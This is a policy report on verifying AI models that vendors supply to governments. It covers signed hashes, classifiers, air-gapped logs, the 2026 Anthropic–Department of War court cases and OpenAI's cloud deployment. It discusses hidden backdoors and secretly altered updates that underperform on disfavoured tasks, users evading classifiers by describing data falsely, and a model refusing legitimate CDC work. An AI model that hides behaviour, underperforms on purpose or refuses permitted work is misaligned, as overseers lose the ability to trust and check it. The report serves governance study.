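# Two-way verification between frontier AI vendors and sovereign customers

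## What each side needs to check, and why isolation makes it hard

In sales of advanced AI models to governments, two-way verification means giving each side evidence about the other's conduct. The company wants to know that the government keeps to the agreed limits on the model's use, and the government wants to know that the company cannot secretly change how the model behaves. Arms-control inspectors have worked on roughly similar problems for decades, but an AI model is a set of computer files, which the government often runs on a network with no outside connection.

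On May 1, 2026, the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a letter to the department's head that it had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use". Outsiders therefore know little about what limits the contracts contain and even less about how anyone checks compliance.

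### The parties and the pieces

The vendor is the company that trained the model and supplies it or runs it. The customer is a state body such as a defence ministry, and a *sovereign* customer is one that will not accept outside control over systems it depends on. Such customers have a practical reason to refuse. In June 2026, US officials ordered the AI company Anthropic to limit foreign access to two of its models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). A foreign ministry that had built its work around either model would have had no say in that decision.

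An integrator, a contractor or cloud provider that installs the model in the customer's systems, usually stands between vendor and customer. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) observed in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, separates such roles because each allows a different kind of cheating: whoever deploys a model can lie about which model is running, and whoever retrains it can undo the vendor's safety training. The integrator works for the customer, so the vendor must treat it as part of the customer's side. The customer also has reason to check the integrator, whose staff handle every incoming file.

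The vendor mostly supplies weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Ordinary software keeps a given piece of information in a given place. In a neural network, knowledge is spread across a vast number of weighted connections, according to CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a document from an industry coalition on AI security. Reading the weights therefore does not reveal what the model will do, but a copy of them is enough to run the model or to alter it through further training (fine-tuning).

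Limits on use take two main forms. A usage policy consists of contract terms that prohibit certain uses. It works through the threat of termination or a lawsuit, and only if someone discovers the breach. A safety classifier is a separate program that scores the model's inputs and outputs and may block them. It acts immediately, but only on traffic that passes through it, and only while the machine's operator leaves it on.

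Two standard computer security tools help verify the files themselves. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and the calculation is designed so that nobody can find a second file with the same hash. A digital signature shows who vouched for a hash. The vendor signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the vendor signed it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes the procedure for models, which come as a bundle of weights, configuration files and other parts. The vendor hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The recipient checks the signature, computes hashes from the files on its own disk and compares them with those in the manifest. Ideally, it repeats these checks immediately before loading the model into memory, because the files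 could change after delivery.

A successful comparison shows that nobody altered the files between the signing and the check. CoSAI says explicitly that it does not guarantee how well or how fairly the model performs. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from the cyber agencies of eight countries, adds that such methods verify a file only against its source and miss any change made before publication. This matters a great deal if the customer's worry is the vendor itself, since a vendor can just as easily sign a sabotaged model.

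The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2020) defines an isolated, or air-gapped, network as one that has no physical connection to another system and exchanges data with it only by hand, under human control. People still carry disks in and out, and a new model arrives that way.

### Four questions

Suppose a ministry receives version 1 of a model on an isolated network. The contract bans one use, which is searching bulk data about the country's own citizens. A year later, the vendor delivers version 2. The first two questions below are the vendor's, and the other two are the ministry's.

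1. Completeness: is the record of use complete?
2. Permission: were the recorded uses permitted?
3. Identity: is the running model the one the customer accepted?
4. Hidden behaviour: does that model contain behaviour that nobody disclosed?

The vendor cannot easily tell whether a log is complete. Suppose the ministry logs its requests to version 1 and shows the vendor 40,000 entries. The log would look the same if someone had deleted 200 entries, or if it were an accurate record of one machine while a second copy of the weights ran on another. The contract term is a ban, so the vendor needs evidence that something did *not* happen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building checks into AI chips, outlines how one might support this kind of negative claim by gathering receipts for everything a set of chips did over a month and using them to show what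 the chips did not do. The argument holds only if the receipts cover the whole month and all the chips.

Checking that a log is complete is separate from checking that the logged uses were permitted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also separates checking whether declared computing work complies with the rules from checking whether the declaration is comprehensive. Suppose the ministry's log is complete and includes a request for the model to find patterns in the travel records of 3,000 people. Whether the contract bans this depends on who the people are, which the text of the request may not show.

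Even a weak classifier could do the first sorting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues, for treaties between states, that a serious violation probably takes many requests and that finding one of them is enough. If a classifier catches only 5% of forbidden requests, and its misses are independent of one another, the chance that it catches at least one of a hundred is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a classifier that misses one request will tend to miss others worded like it. The classifier also can't catch requests that never reach it, which the paper identifies as a major hurdle. Another is confirming that a flagged request really is a violation without leaking what was in it, and this gets harder with scale. The US Defense Department, in a statement that Warren quotes, counted tens of millions of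 prompts from its staff in five months. On ten million prompts, a classifier that wrongly flags one in a thousand raises ten thousand false alarms, and for each of them somebody both sides trust has to read a government's request.

For version 1, the ministry's identity question is mostly easier to answer. The ministry tests the model on arrival, records its hashes in a register of approved versions, as NCSC New Zealand and its partner agencies advise, and compares them whenever the model starts. But the hashed files may not be the ones the machine actually loaded, so the comparison has to cover the loaded files. A model can also behave quite differently under new standing instructions or behind a different classifier, even when its weights are identical, so the register has to cover the instructions and classifier too.

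When version 2 arrives, the old hashes no longer help, because an improved model and a sabotaged one would both fail to match version 1. The signature shows who made version 2. To check anything else, the ministry has to repeat its acceptance testing, the tests it runs before a version goes into use. From then on, the log also has to record which version answered each request. The ministry could avoid this work by refusing the update, but it would then be left with an ageing model while other states adopt newer ones.

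Hidden behaviour is the hardest of the four to check. The eight agencies describe a backdoor as a hidden trigger that makes a model behave abnormally when activated and normally the rest of the time. Tests that don't activate the trigger won't reveal a backdoor in version 2. Weights also emit nothing that an inspector could measure from outside. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the two missiles apart by their neutron emissions.

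Secrecy complicates all four checks. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that states fear others will exploit weaknesses in their military systems, and companies fear competitors will learn their methods. The vendor has reason to keep its training methods from the ministry. The ministry also has good reason to keep its acceptance tests from the vendor, because a developer who knows what is in the tests can train a model to pass them.

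### What the isolated network takes away

A vendor polices use of models on its own servers by monitoring activity. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how detection tools and other sources turn up suspicious activity, investigators review it and try to work out who is responsible, and the company bans the accounts. According to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals in that period and overturned 42,000 bans, so a vendor can make mistakes even when it sees all the traffic. Monitoring can catch the kinds of use that defence contracts tend to involve. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes surveillance and conventional weapons development among the activities the company found and stopped.

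Every step of that routine needs traffic on the vendor's machines, or at least an account that the vendor can close. On an isolated network the vendor has neither, because the ministry's staff send their requests to the ministry's own computers. The vendor therefore can't see those requests or act on them.

Restoring the vendor's view of requests through a network connection would defeat the purpose of isolating the network. The requests are secret, and even an hourly count of them could reveal that an operation is under way. A channel that lets the vendor send an improved classifier could also carry an altered model or an instruction to stop working, which are the kinds of interference the ministry isolated its network to prevent.

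Carrying the log out by hand avoids a network connection, but the ministry still decides what leaves the building. It will review the log first and black out whatever is secret, so the vendor again can't tell whether the log is complete. Any evidence the vendor gets has first been handled by the party it is about. Software that the vendor installs inside the network to write honest summaries has the same problem because it runs on a machine the ministry controls. The ministry, in turn, has to trust a program from the vendor.

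Ansari's survey rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on models in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none is rated adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. The grades are mostly one person's judgement; a second rater reviewed seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. Still, the general finding is to be expected when the party being inspected owns the machines and employs the people who run them.

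### Three ways to supply a model

How hard each question is depends on who holds the weights. In the simplest arrangement, the vendor hands the model over and plays no further part in running it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records this arrangement for Anthropic's models on US defence systems. Identity is easier to check in this case because the files stay unchanged on machines the vendor cannot reach. Hidden behaviour is somewhat easier to check too, since the customer can test a fixed model for as long as it likes. Completeness and permission, however, are harder to check than in any other arrangement.

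A vendor can instead run the model itself in a government cloud. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes this arrangement, with classifiers that the company operates and updates. Completeness and permission become easier to check, at least for requests that go through the vendor's system. Identity becomes harder to check, because the vendor now runs the model and could swap it, and the customer's tests for hidden behaviour apply only to the model that was running on the day of the test.

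Anyone can download a model with open weights. The US agreements of May 2026 include Reflection, a startup that the German broadcaster DW describes as a maker of open-source AI, although Warren noted in July that it had yet to release a model publicly. A customer can easily check its copy of an open model against a published hash, and hidden behaviour is easier to search for because researchers anywhere can examine the same files. The vendor is unlikely to be able to answer either of its own questions. It sees no log and may have no contract with the user beyond a licence, and fine-tuning can remove the controls built into the model. If a ministry fine-tunes its download, the result is a new model with a new hash, which needs testing from the start.

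## A model handed over: the court record in Anthropic v. Department of War

When a vendor hands over its weights and takes no part in running the model, outsiders rarely learn what either side can still see or do. The best public evidence comes from two court cases Anthropic brought in 2026 against the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, at first largely arguing that the company might switch off or alter models it had already supplied. To fight the label, Anthropic's executives had to describe in signed declarations how delivery worked, and the department had to respond.

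### Two banned uses and two statutes

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still banned "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare".

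In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began to discuss putting Claude on another of the department's platforms. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, one on autonomous killing and one on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, or perhaps be subjected to a law that compels companies to supply goods essential to national security. Amodei refused on February 26.

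The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on March 3 Hegseth made the designation formal. He relied on two statutes with similar wording. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under the second, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
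| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what effect | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function |
| Outcome | California district court set the designation aside, August 27 | D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, September 25 |

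Both statutes also require the head of the department to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". A reliable way to check what a vendor has delivered could well be a less intrusive measure, so this clause connects the litigation to verification more directly than any other part of either law.

### What Anthropic could see and do after delivery

The US District Court for the Northern District of California began its August order with the undisputed facts. Most of the technical facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business.

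The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes the model's behavior, safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and a usage policy that binds users. On Claude Gov, the safeguards consist of one limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block a prompt or affect what the model does. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the order does not specify who can. The customer's side therefore holds a record that bears on whether the department follows the usage policy, but Anthropic cannot use it to check.

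Anthropic also cannot see the department's prompts or directly observe how the department uses the model. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

According to Ramasamy, Anthropic's control over the model itself also ends at delivery. A deployed model does not change or degrade on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To update a model, the company has to train a new one that completely replaces it, because a model cannot be patched like ordinary software. Before any new version goes into use, the department and the cloud providers that host it run security tests and evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with that of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to the department's feedback.

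Ramasamy's account is "undisputed" only in the sense that the department produced no evidence against it. The account comes from a vendor that wanted to win, and no outside engineer checked it for the court. But the department controlled the systems and had a strong motive to contradict Ramasamy. It had begun an audit of its existing Anthropic technology for "malicious or unintended software intrusions", and it never claimed that the audit had found any. The lack of contrary evidence therefore supports the account better than a vendor's assurance alone would, though not as well as an independent inspection.

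Two episodes in the record show what a vendor does when it cannot see how a customer uses its model. In the first, an Anthropic executive asked one of the department's software contractors about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, based on press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use. The department nevertheless listed the executive's question among its reasons for the designation.

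The second episode took place in a negotiating meeting in December 2025. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the department, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of the two bans. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Still, a military would understandably dislike the arrangement, because the vendor would learn of an operation while it was under way and could refuse the exception.

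### From a kill switch to a poisoned update

The designation rested on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the department had crossed one of its red lines. In a declaration of March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would do so before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, omitted that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, the department's lawyers were telling the California court that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". The threat they now described was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would deliver a new version it had secretly altered.

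The court counted this change of position against the department. But its later argument is a far stronger account of what a vendor could do than its first.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted, as Anthropic says openly, that the company trains Claude to follow a "constitution" of principles and values and has disabled certain tasks outright, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. Every version therefore contains some of Anthropic's judgments. Katsas added that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The California order describes one mild incident of this kind. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with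 the government to fix the problem. The restrictions had interfered with legitimate public work, though nobody had meant to obstruct the agency.

The department worried more about changes it wouldn't notice than about open refusals, which are at least easy to spot. Its lawyers argued that because nobody can read a model's behaviour off its weights, an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" could introduce weaknesses that are hard to detect. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, described the fear as one of undisclosed guardrails built into the product. If a future version did slightly worse work whenever a task looked like domestic surveillance, for example, its users would see mediocre results and have no particular reason to suspect intent. The judges in Washington took the opacity of models seriously. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic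 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model would remain unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

On this view, Anthropic also had a respectable motive. It had said publicly that two uses of its product were unsafe or wrong, and a company that sincerely believes this might feel justified in making the product bad at them. The lawyers wrote that even if Anthropic signed the department's contract, it might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model", whatever the contract allowed. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side in Washington, made a milder argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical technology reserves control over lawful military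 uses.

Static models do not answer this argument, because the protection lasts only until the department needs a newer version.

Cleared engineers are another conceivable route into an isolated system, since they can work on it in person. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, which allowed it to support classified projects. But it is undisputed that Anthropic's only role in deployment was to supply the model to the department or its main contractor, so its engineers would have had no routine reason to touch the running system.

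The weak point of the government's case is that almost all of it applies to every vendor. The department conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from other vendors because the department no longer trusted it, and that loss of trust came from the company's public refusal. A public refusal is an odd sign of sabotage, since a company that planned to tamper with its models in secret would do better to sign whatever the customer proposed.

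### Why the California court set one designation aside

Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the August order, read section 3252 as a law about covert acts. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and in its 2012 instructions the department referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". In Lin's view, a supplier did not become an "adversary" by arguing openly over contract terms. She found no reason in the record to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage anything. She observed that many of the department's IT suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update.

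The judge relied on the department's own procedures to assess the risk of a poisoned version. The department tests each model before use with the kinds of prompts it expects to use, and it decides when a new model goes live. Its lawyers offered no evidence that those tests would miss a weakness that Anthropic had introduced. Because the finding rests on that lack of evidence, the court did not need to decide whether the tests would catch a deliberate alteration, and it did not decide this.

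The department's case was weakest on less intrusive measures. Hegseth had declared several times that none were reasonably available, but Lin found no evidence that anyone had considered any. The statute also requires the secretary to tell Congress which measures he considered and why they were inadequate. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees without including that discussion. One obvious alternative was to stop buying from Anthropic, which had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department replied that this would leave Claude in other contractors' products. Lin answered that Michael had not raised this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

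Lin also doubted that the department believed its own assessment. The department's regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but this assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. On March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The department also argued that Anthropic might tamper with its models even after signing. But if signing would not have removed the risk, the company's refusal to sign could hardly explain why the department found it so dangerous. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. She also held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic due process.

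### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's running summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court also asked the parties how Anthropic can affect models it has already delivered.

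On September 25 the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, based the decision on the broader wording of section 4713. Under that law, "any person" may pose a supply chain risk, and it is enough that the person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority read the law as not requiring a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes Katsas as accepting that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions" but replying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

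Anthropic had told the court that it has no back door and no remote kill switch. Katsas did not need to reject that claim. He wrote that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He is right that a frozen model loses its value, but the department knows when a new version arrives and can test and reject it. His argument is therefore strongest for restrictions that a vendor trains into all its models, because rejecting one version would not get the department a version without them from that vendor.

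If, on this reasoning, the training that Anthropic openly describes already counts as manipulation, even a perfect test showing that Claude contains nothing hidden would not have taken the company outside the definition. Such a test could still have mattered under the clause on less intrusive measures, but the majority gave that clause little force. Katsas wrote that Hegseth was entitled to choose "a clean break" over the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude by each of the department's main contractors. A quick, inexpensive way to check might have made that argument harder to sustain, though neither side appears to have offered one.

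Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She added that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same designation.

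Henderson's argument about incentives is stronger than the majority's. Under the majority's reading, a vendor that tells a customer about its restrictions gives the customer evidence for excluding it, and can avoid that risk by keeping quiet, at least until somebody finds out. A customer that fears hidden behaviour should want rules that encourage disclosure. Kevin Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) makes a more lawyerly objection, criticising the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat.

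The two rulings do not formally conflict. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute and held only that those conclusions did not govern the broader one. In practice, the department may keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it, even though one of its two designations was unlawful.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition still appeared to be pending on November 20. Morse thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major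 cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government had separately appealed Lin's preliminary order of March, which blocked the designation while her case went on. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The four questions after delivery

Anthropic had no log to check for completeness. The closest thing was the monitor's risk scores, which would have left the same doubt about missing records as any log the customer keeps. Claude also ran inside other defence contractors' products, and the majority's remark about the expense of inquiring into every contractor's uses suggests that the department itself had no ready list of them. Even an honest customer cannot prove to the vendor that its records are complete if it does not know everywhere the model is running.

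The two bans would be hard to check even with full access to the prompts. Whether a strike counts as autonomous depends on whether a person approved it, which may happen on another system or in a conversation. Surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance over many requests, each of which may look routine. A score attached to a single prompt can't show either the approval or the overall pattern. Anthropic therefore had to rely on the contract and whatever it could learn by asking around, and its one recorded attempt to ask became part of the case against it.

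Only limits trained into the model keep working after the vendor has left. A model trained to decline a task will also decline it on an isolated network where nobody is monitoring it. This also gives sovereign customers more reason to fear trained limits than any other kind, and the D.C. Circuit has now held that such limits can make a vendor a supply chain risk. OpenAI, which announced its own deal with the department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic, has tried to avoid the dilemma by keeping its model on servers where OpenAI can run classifiers.

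The department was in a good position on model identity, because no replacement could go into use without its approval. The order describes tests and approvals but does not mention comparing hashes, so it does not show how the department would know that the model it tested in March was still the one running in June. A substitution by a cloud provider or contractor would not have involved Anthropic, and the litigation did not explore that possibility because it concerned Anthropic's conduct.

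Neither court needed to establish whether Claude contained hidden behaviour, and neither did. Lin required the department to give a concrete reason for suspecting sabotage, and it had none. The majority in Washington accepted the vendor's known influence over each new version as enough of a risk. The judges were in effect deciding who should bear the consequences of not knowing, and they reached opposite results under differently worded laws. The department never explained why its acceptance tests would miss a poisoned version. As evidence that the tests would catch one, Anthropic described them but offered no experiment in which someone had planted a flaw for them to find.

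## A model the vendor keeps running: cloud-only deployment

OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War promises the company much of what Anthropic lacked. The department's staff send requests to a model in a government cloud, and OpenAI runs the software that screens those requests. The two sides reached the agreement on February 27, 2026. OpenAI published extracts the next day and further wording on March 2, so most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from clauses OpenAI chose to publish.

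### The published terms

OpenAI's three "red lines" are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. To enforce them, it relies heavily on what it calls its safety stack, which Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, describes as layers of technical, policy and human controls between a model and its use. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack and will not supply a model without safety training. It also says the arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, including by "running and updating classifiers". The model does not run on edge devices, which can include computers aboard aircraft and drones. According to Goldman, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI would also choose which models to deploy and where, and that if a model refused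 a task, the government would not force the company to make it comply.

The contract clauses are looser than the red lines. They allow use for "all lawful purposes" and forbid using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Warren points out in her letter that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The department's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and she asks how officials decide what is appropriate. Much of the ban therefore depends on a policy the customer writes.

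OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. The published text supports this only in part. A sentence about testing weapons before deployment gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, but the sentence restricting autonomous weapons gives no date. Unpublished clauses may tie that restriction to current policy as well.

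The March 2 amendment changed the surveillance clause. The original clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", which, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted, did not prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

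The exclusion of intelligence agencies is probably the easiest of these terms to check, because it depends on who has an account. The surveillance clause is much harder to check, because words such as "intentional" and "deliberate" make compliance depend on a user's state of mind, which logs don't record. Lawyers and OpenAI employees objected that these words leave room for surveillance that the government calls incidental, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

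This may no longer be the whole text. OpenAI's page described the deployment in the same words in August 2026. But OpenAI was among the eight companies in the department's announcement of May 1, and Warren asked in July whether the terms agreed by then matched those of February 28. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on documents obtained by suing the government, reports that the February 27 contract has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely.

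### What a classifier can and cannot see

Suppose an analyst pastes in a table of 50,000 phone locations and asks which phones are often found together. A classifier can score the request before the model receives it. A classifier can also score the model's answer, such as a list of twelve device numbers. If either score is too high, the system can block the exchange or mark it for a person to review.

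A vendor that runs this system can count the requests it handled and record which model version answered each one, so it has a good answer to the completeness question for its own servers. If it keeps a history, it can also look for patterns across requests, such as the same office asking about phone locations every day for a month.

The vendor still would not know whose phones they were. The table might describe foreign soldiers abroad or people in Ohio, and the department might have bought the data or collected it under a warrant. The vendor also cannot see how the answer is used once it leaves the system. Another program might match the twelve numbers to names. An officer might check the list carefully, or a weapon might act on it without human review. None of this has to appear in the prompt or the output.

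The record also covers only OpenAI's own service. The Department of War wants an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock" (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*), with products from several companies on the same classified networks. If OpenAI's classifier blocks a request, the analyst may be able to send it to another company's model. OpenAI would see one refused request, or nothing if the analyst went to the other model first.

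It is also unclear how much of the record reaches OpenAI as a company. The prompts are classified, so most OpenAI employees could not lawfully read them. OpenAI says that cleared staff are "in the loop" but does not explain what they see or what they may report to managers without clearances. "Independently" is therefore a strong word, given that the customer controls access to both the network and the secrets on it.

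OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it found a violation, "as with any contract". Termination matters more here than it did for Anthropic, because a company that runs the service may be able to stop it. Michael had wrongly accused Anthropic of posing that danger. By OpenAI's description, the department accepted an arrangement that gives a vendor far more control over a running system than Anthropic had, on the same day it broke with Anthropic. The secret terms may limit that control, for instance by requiring notice before any interruption.

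### "Safety theater"

The best-known criticism of the arrangement came from a competitor, Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California attributes it to an internal memo that Dario Amodei reportedly sent to staff on February 27. In the memo, which The Information published, he called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". The Decoder quotes a slightly milder version, in which he judged such approaches "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He gave no measurements to support those percentages. Fortune (2026) reported that he apologised after the leak.

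Amodei argued more specifically that a model cannot determine whether a person will approve what happens next, whether the data in front of it describes Americans, or whether customers supplied that data with consent or somebody bought it in "sketchier ways". He added that refusals are unreliable and that users can often get around them by describing the data falsely. He also wrote that Palantir, the contractor through which Anthropic served US agencies, had offered both companies a classifier that would supposedly block certain applications. He thought its real purpose was to placate unhappy employees. Even with a classifier, if the integrator ran it, the vendor would be relying on a company that works for the customer.

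In its published defence, OpenAI responds to Anthropic's public arguments but does not mention the memo. OpenAI argues that several layers of protection work better than a usage policy alone, and that other labs had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on such policies. The court record largely supports the second claim, since Claude Gov had only a limited monitor whose scores Anthropic could not read. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement contains the restrictions and that OpenAI's tools refuse uses that cross its red lines.

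OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only model cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on board. This argument is reasonable for a drone that must keep flying after it loses its radio link, but weaker for a model in a data centre that picks targets and sends them to a weapon over a network.

Amodei was right that classifiers cannot determine whether a use is permitted when the answer depends on facts outside the text. But 20% is still better than a contract clause the vendor cannot monitor. A classifier would probably catch a user who carelessly states a forbidden purpose, and it might deter others who know their requests are recorded. It would do little to stop an office that has decided a use is lawful and words its requests accordingly.

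### Refusals that change after acceptance

The customer has a different complaint about the same classifiers, which is that the vendor can change them after acceptance tests. The department could test a version of Claude and then keep using exactly that version. If OpenAI tightens a classifier in June, the system will start refusing questions that it answered during acceptance tests in March, and a hash of the weights will not show the change.

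New refusals are hard to find before they matter. Suppose an update causes the system to refuse one in 500 of an office's questions. If the office reruns 200 typical questions after the update, the chance of seeing at least one new refusal is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33%. Staff would soon discover the change in daily work, but possibly during an emergency. Rerunning the questions also helps only if the office knows that an update has happened.

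The public record doesn't show who approves such updates. "Full discretion" suggests that OpenAI decides alone, but the blacked-out oversight section may well give the department a say. The terms were unsettled when the parties announced them. On March 4, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's US national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said the safeguard terms "are still being negotiated", with a three-month implementation period to work out technical mechanisms and particular uses. The department does examine such products before adopting them. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the department spent months on security tests before approving a separate ChatGPT service for unclassified work.

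The department appears to have tried to limit refusals by contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of the contract that called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the clause and that the signed agreement does not contain it. Biddle had requested only final documents, however, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then told him hours later to disregard the confirmation. Even if the clause appeared only in a draft, it shows that the department wanted few refusals. It would have been awkward to enforce, since a low refusal rate could result from a permissive classifier or from a month of harmless questions.

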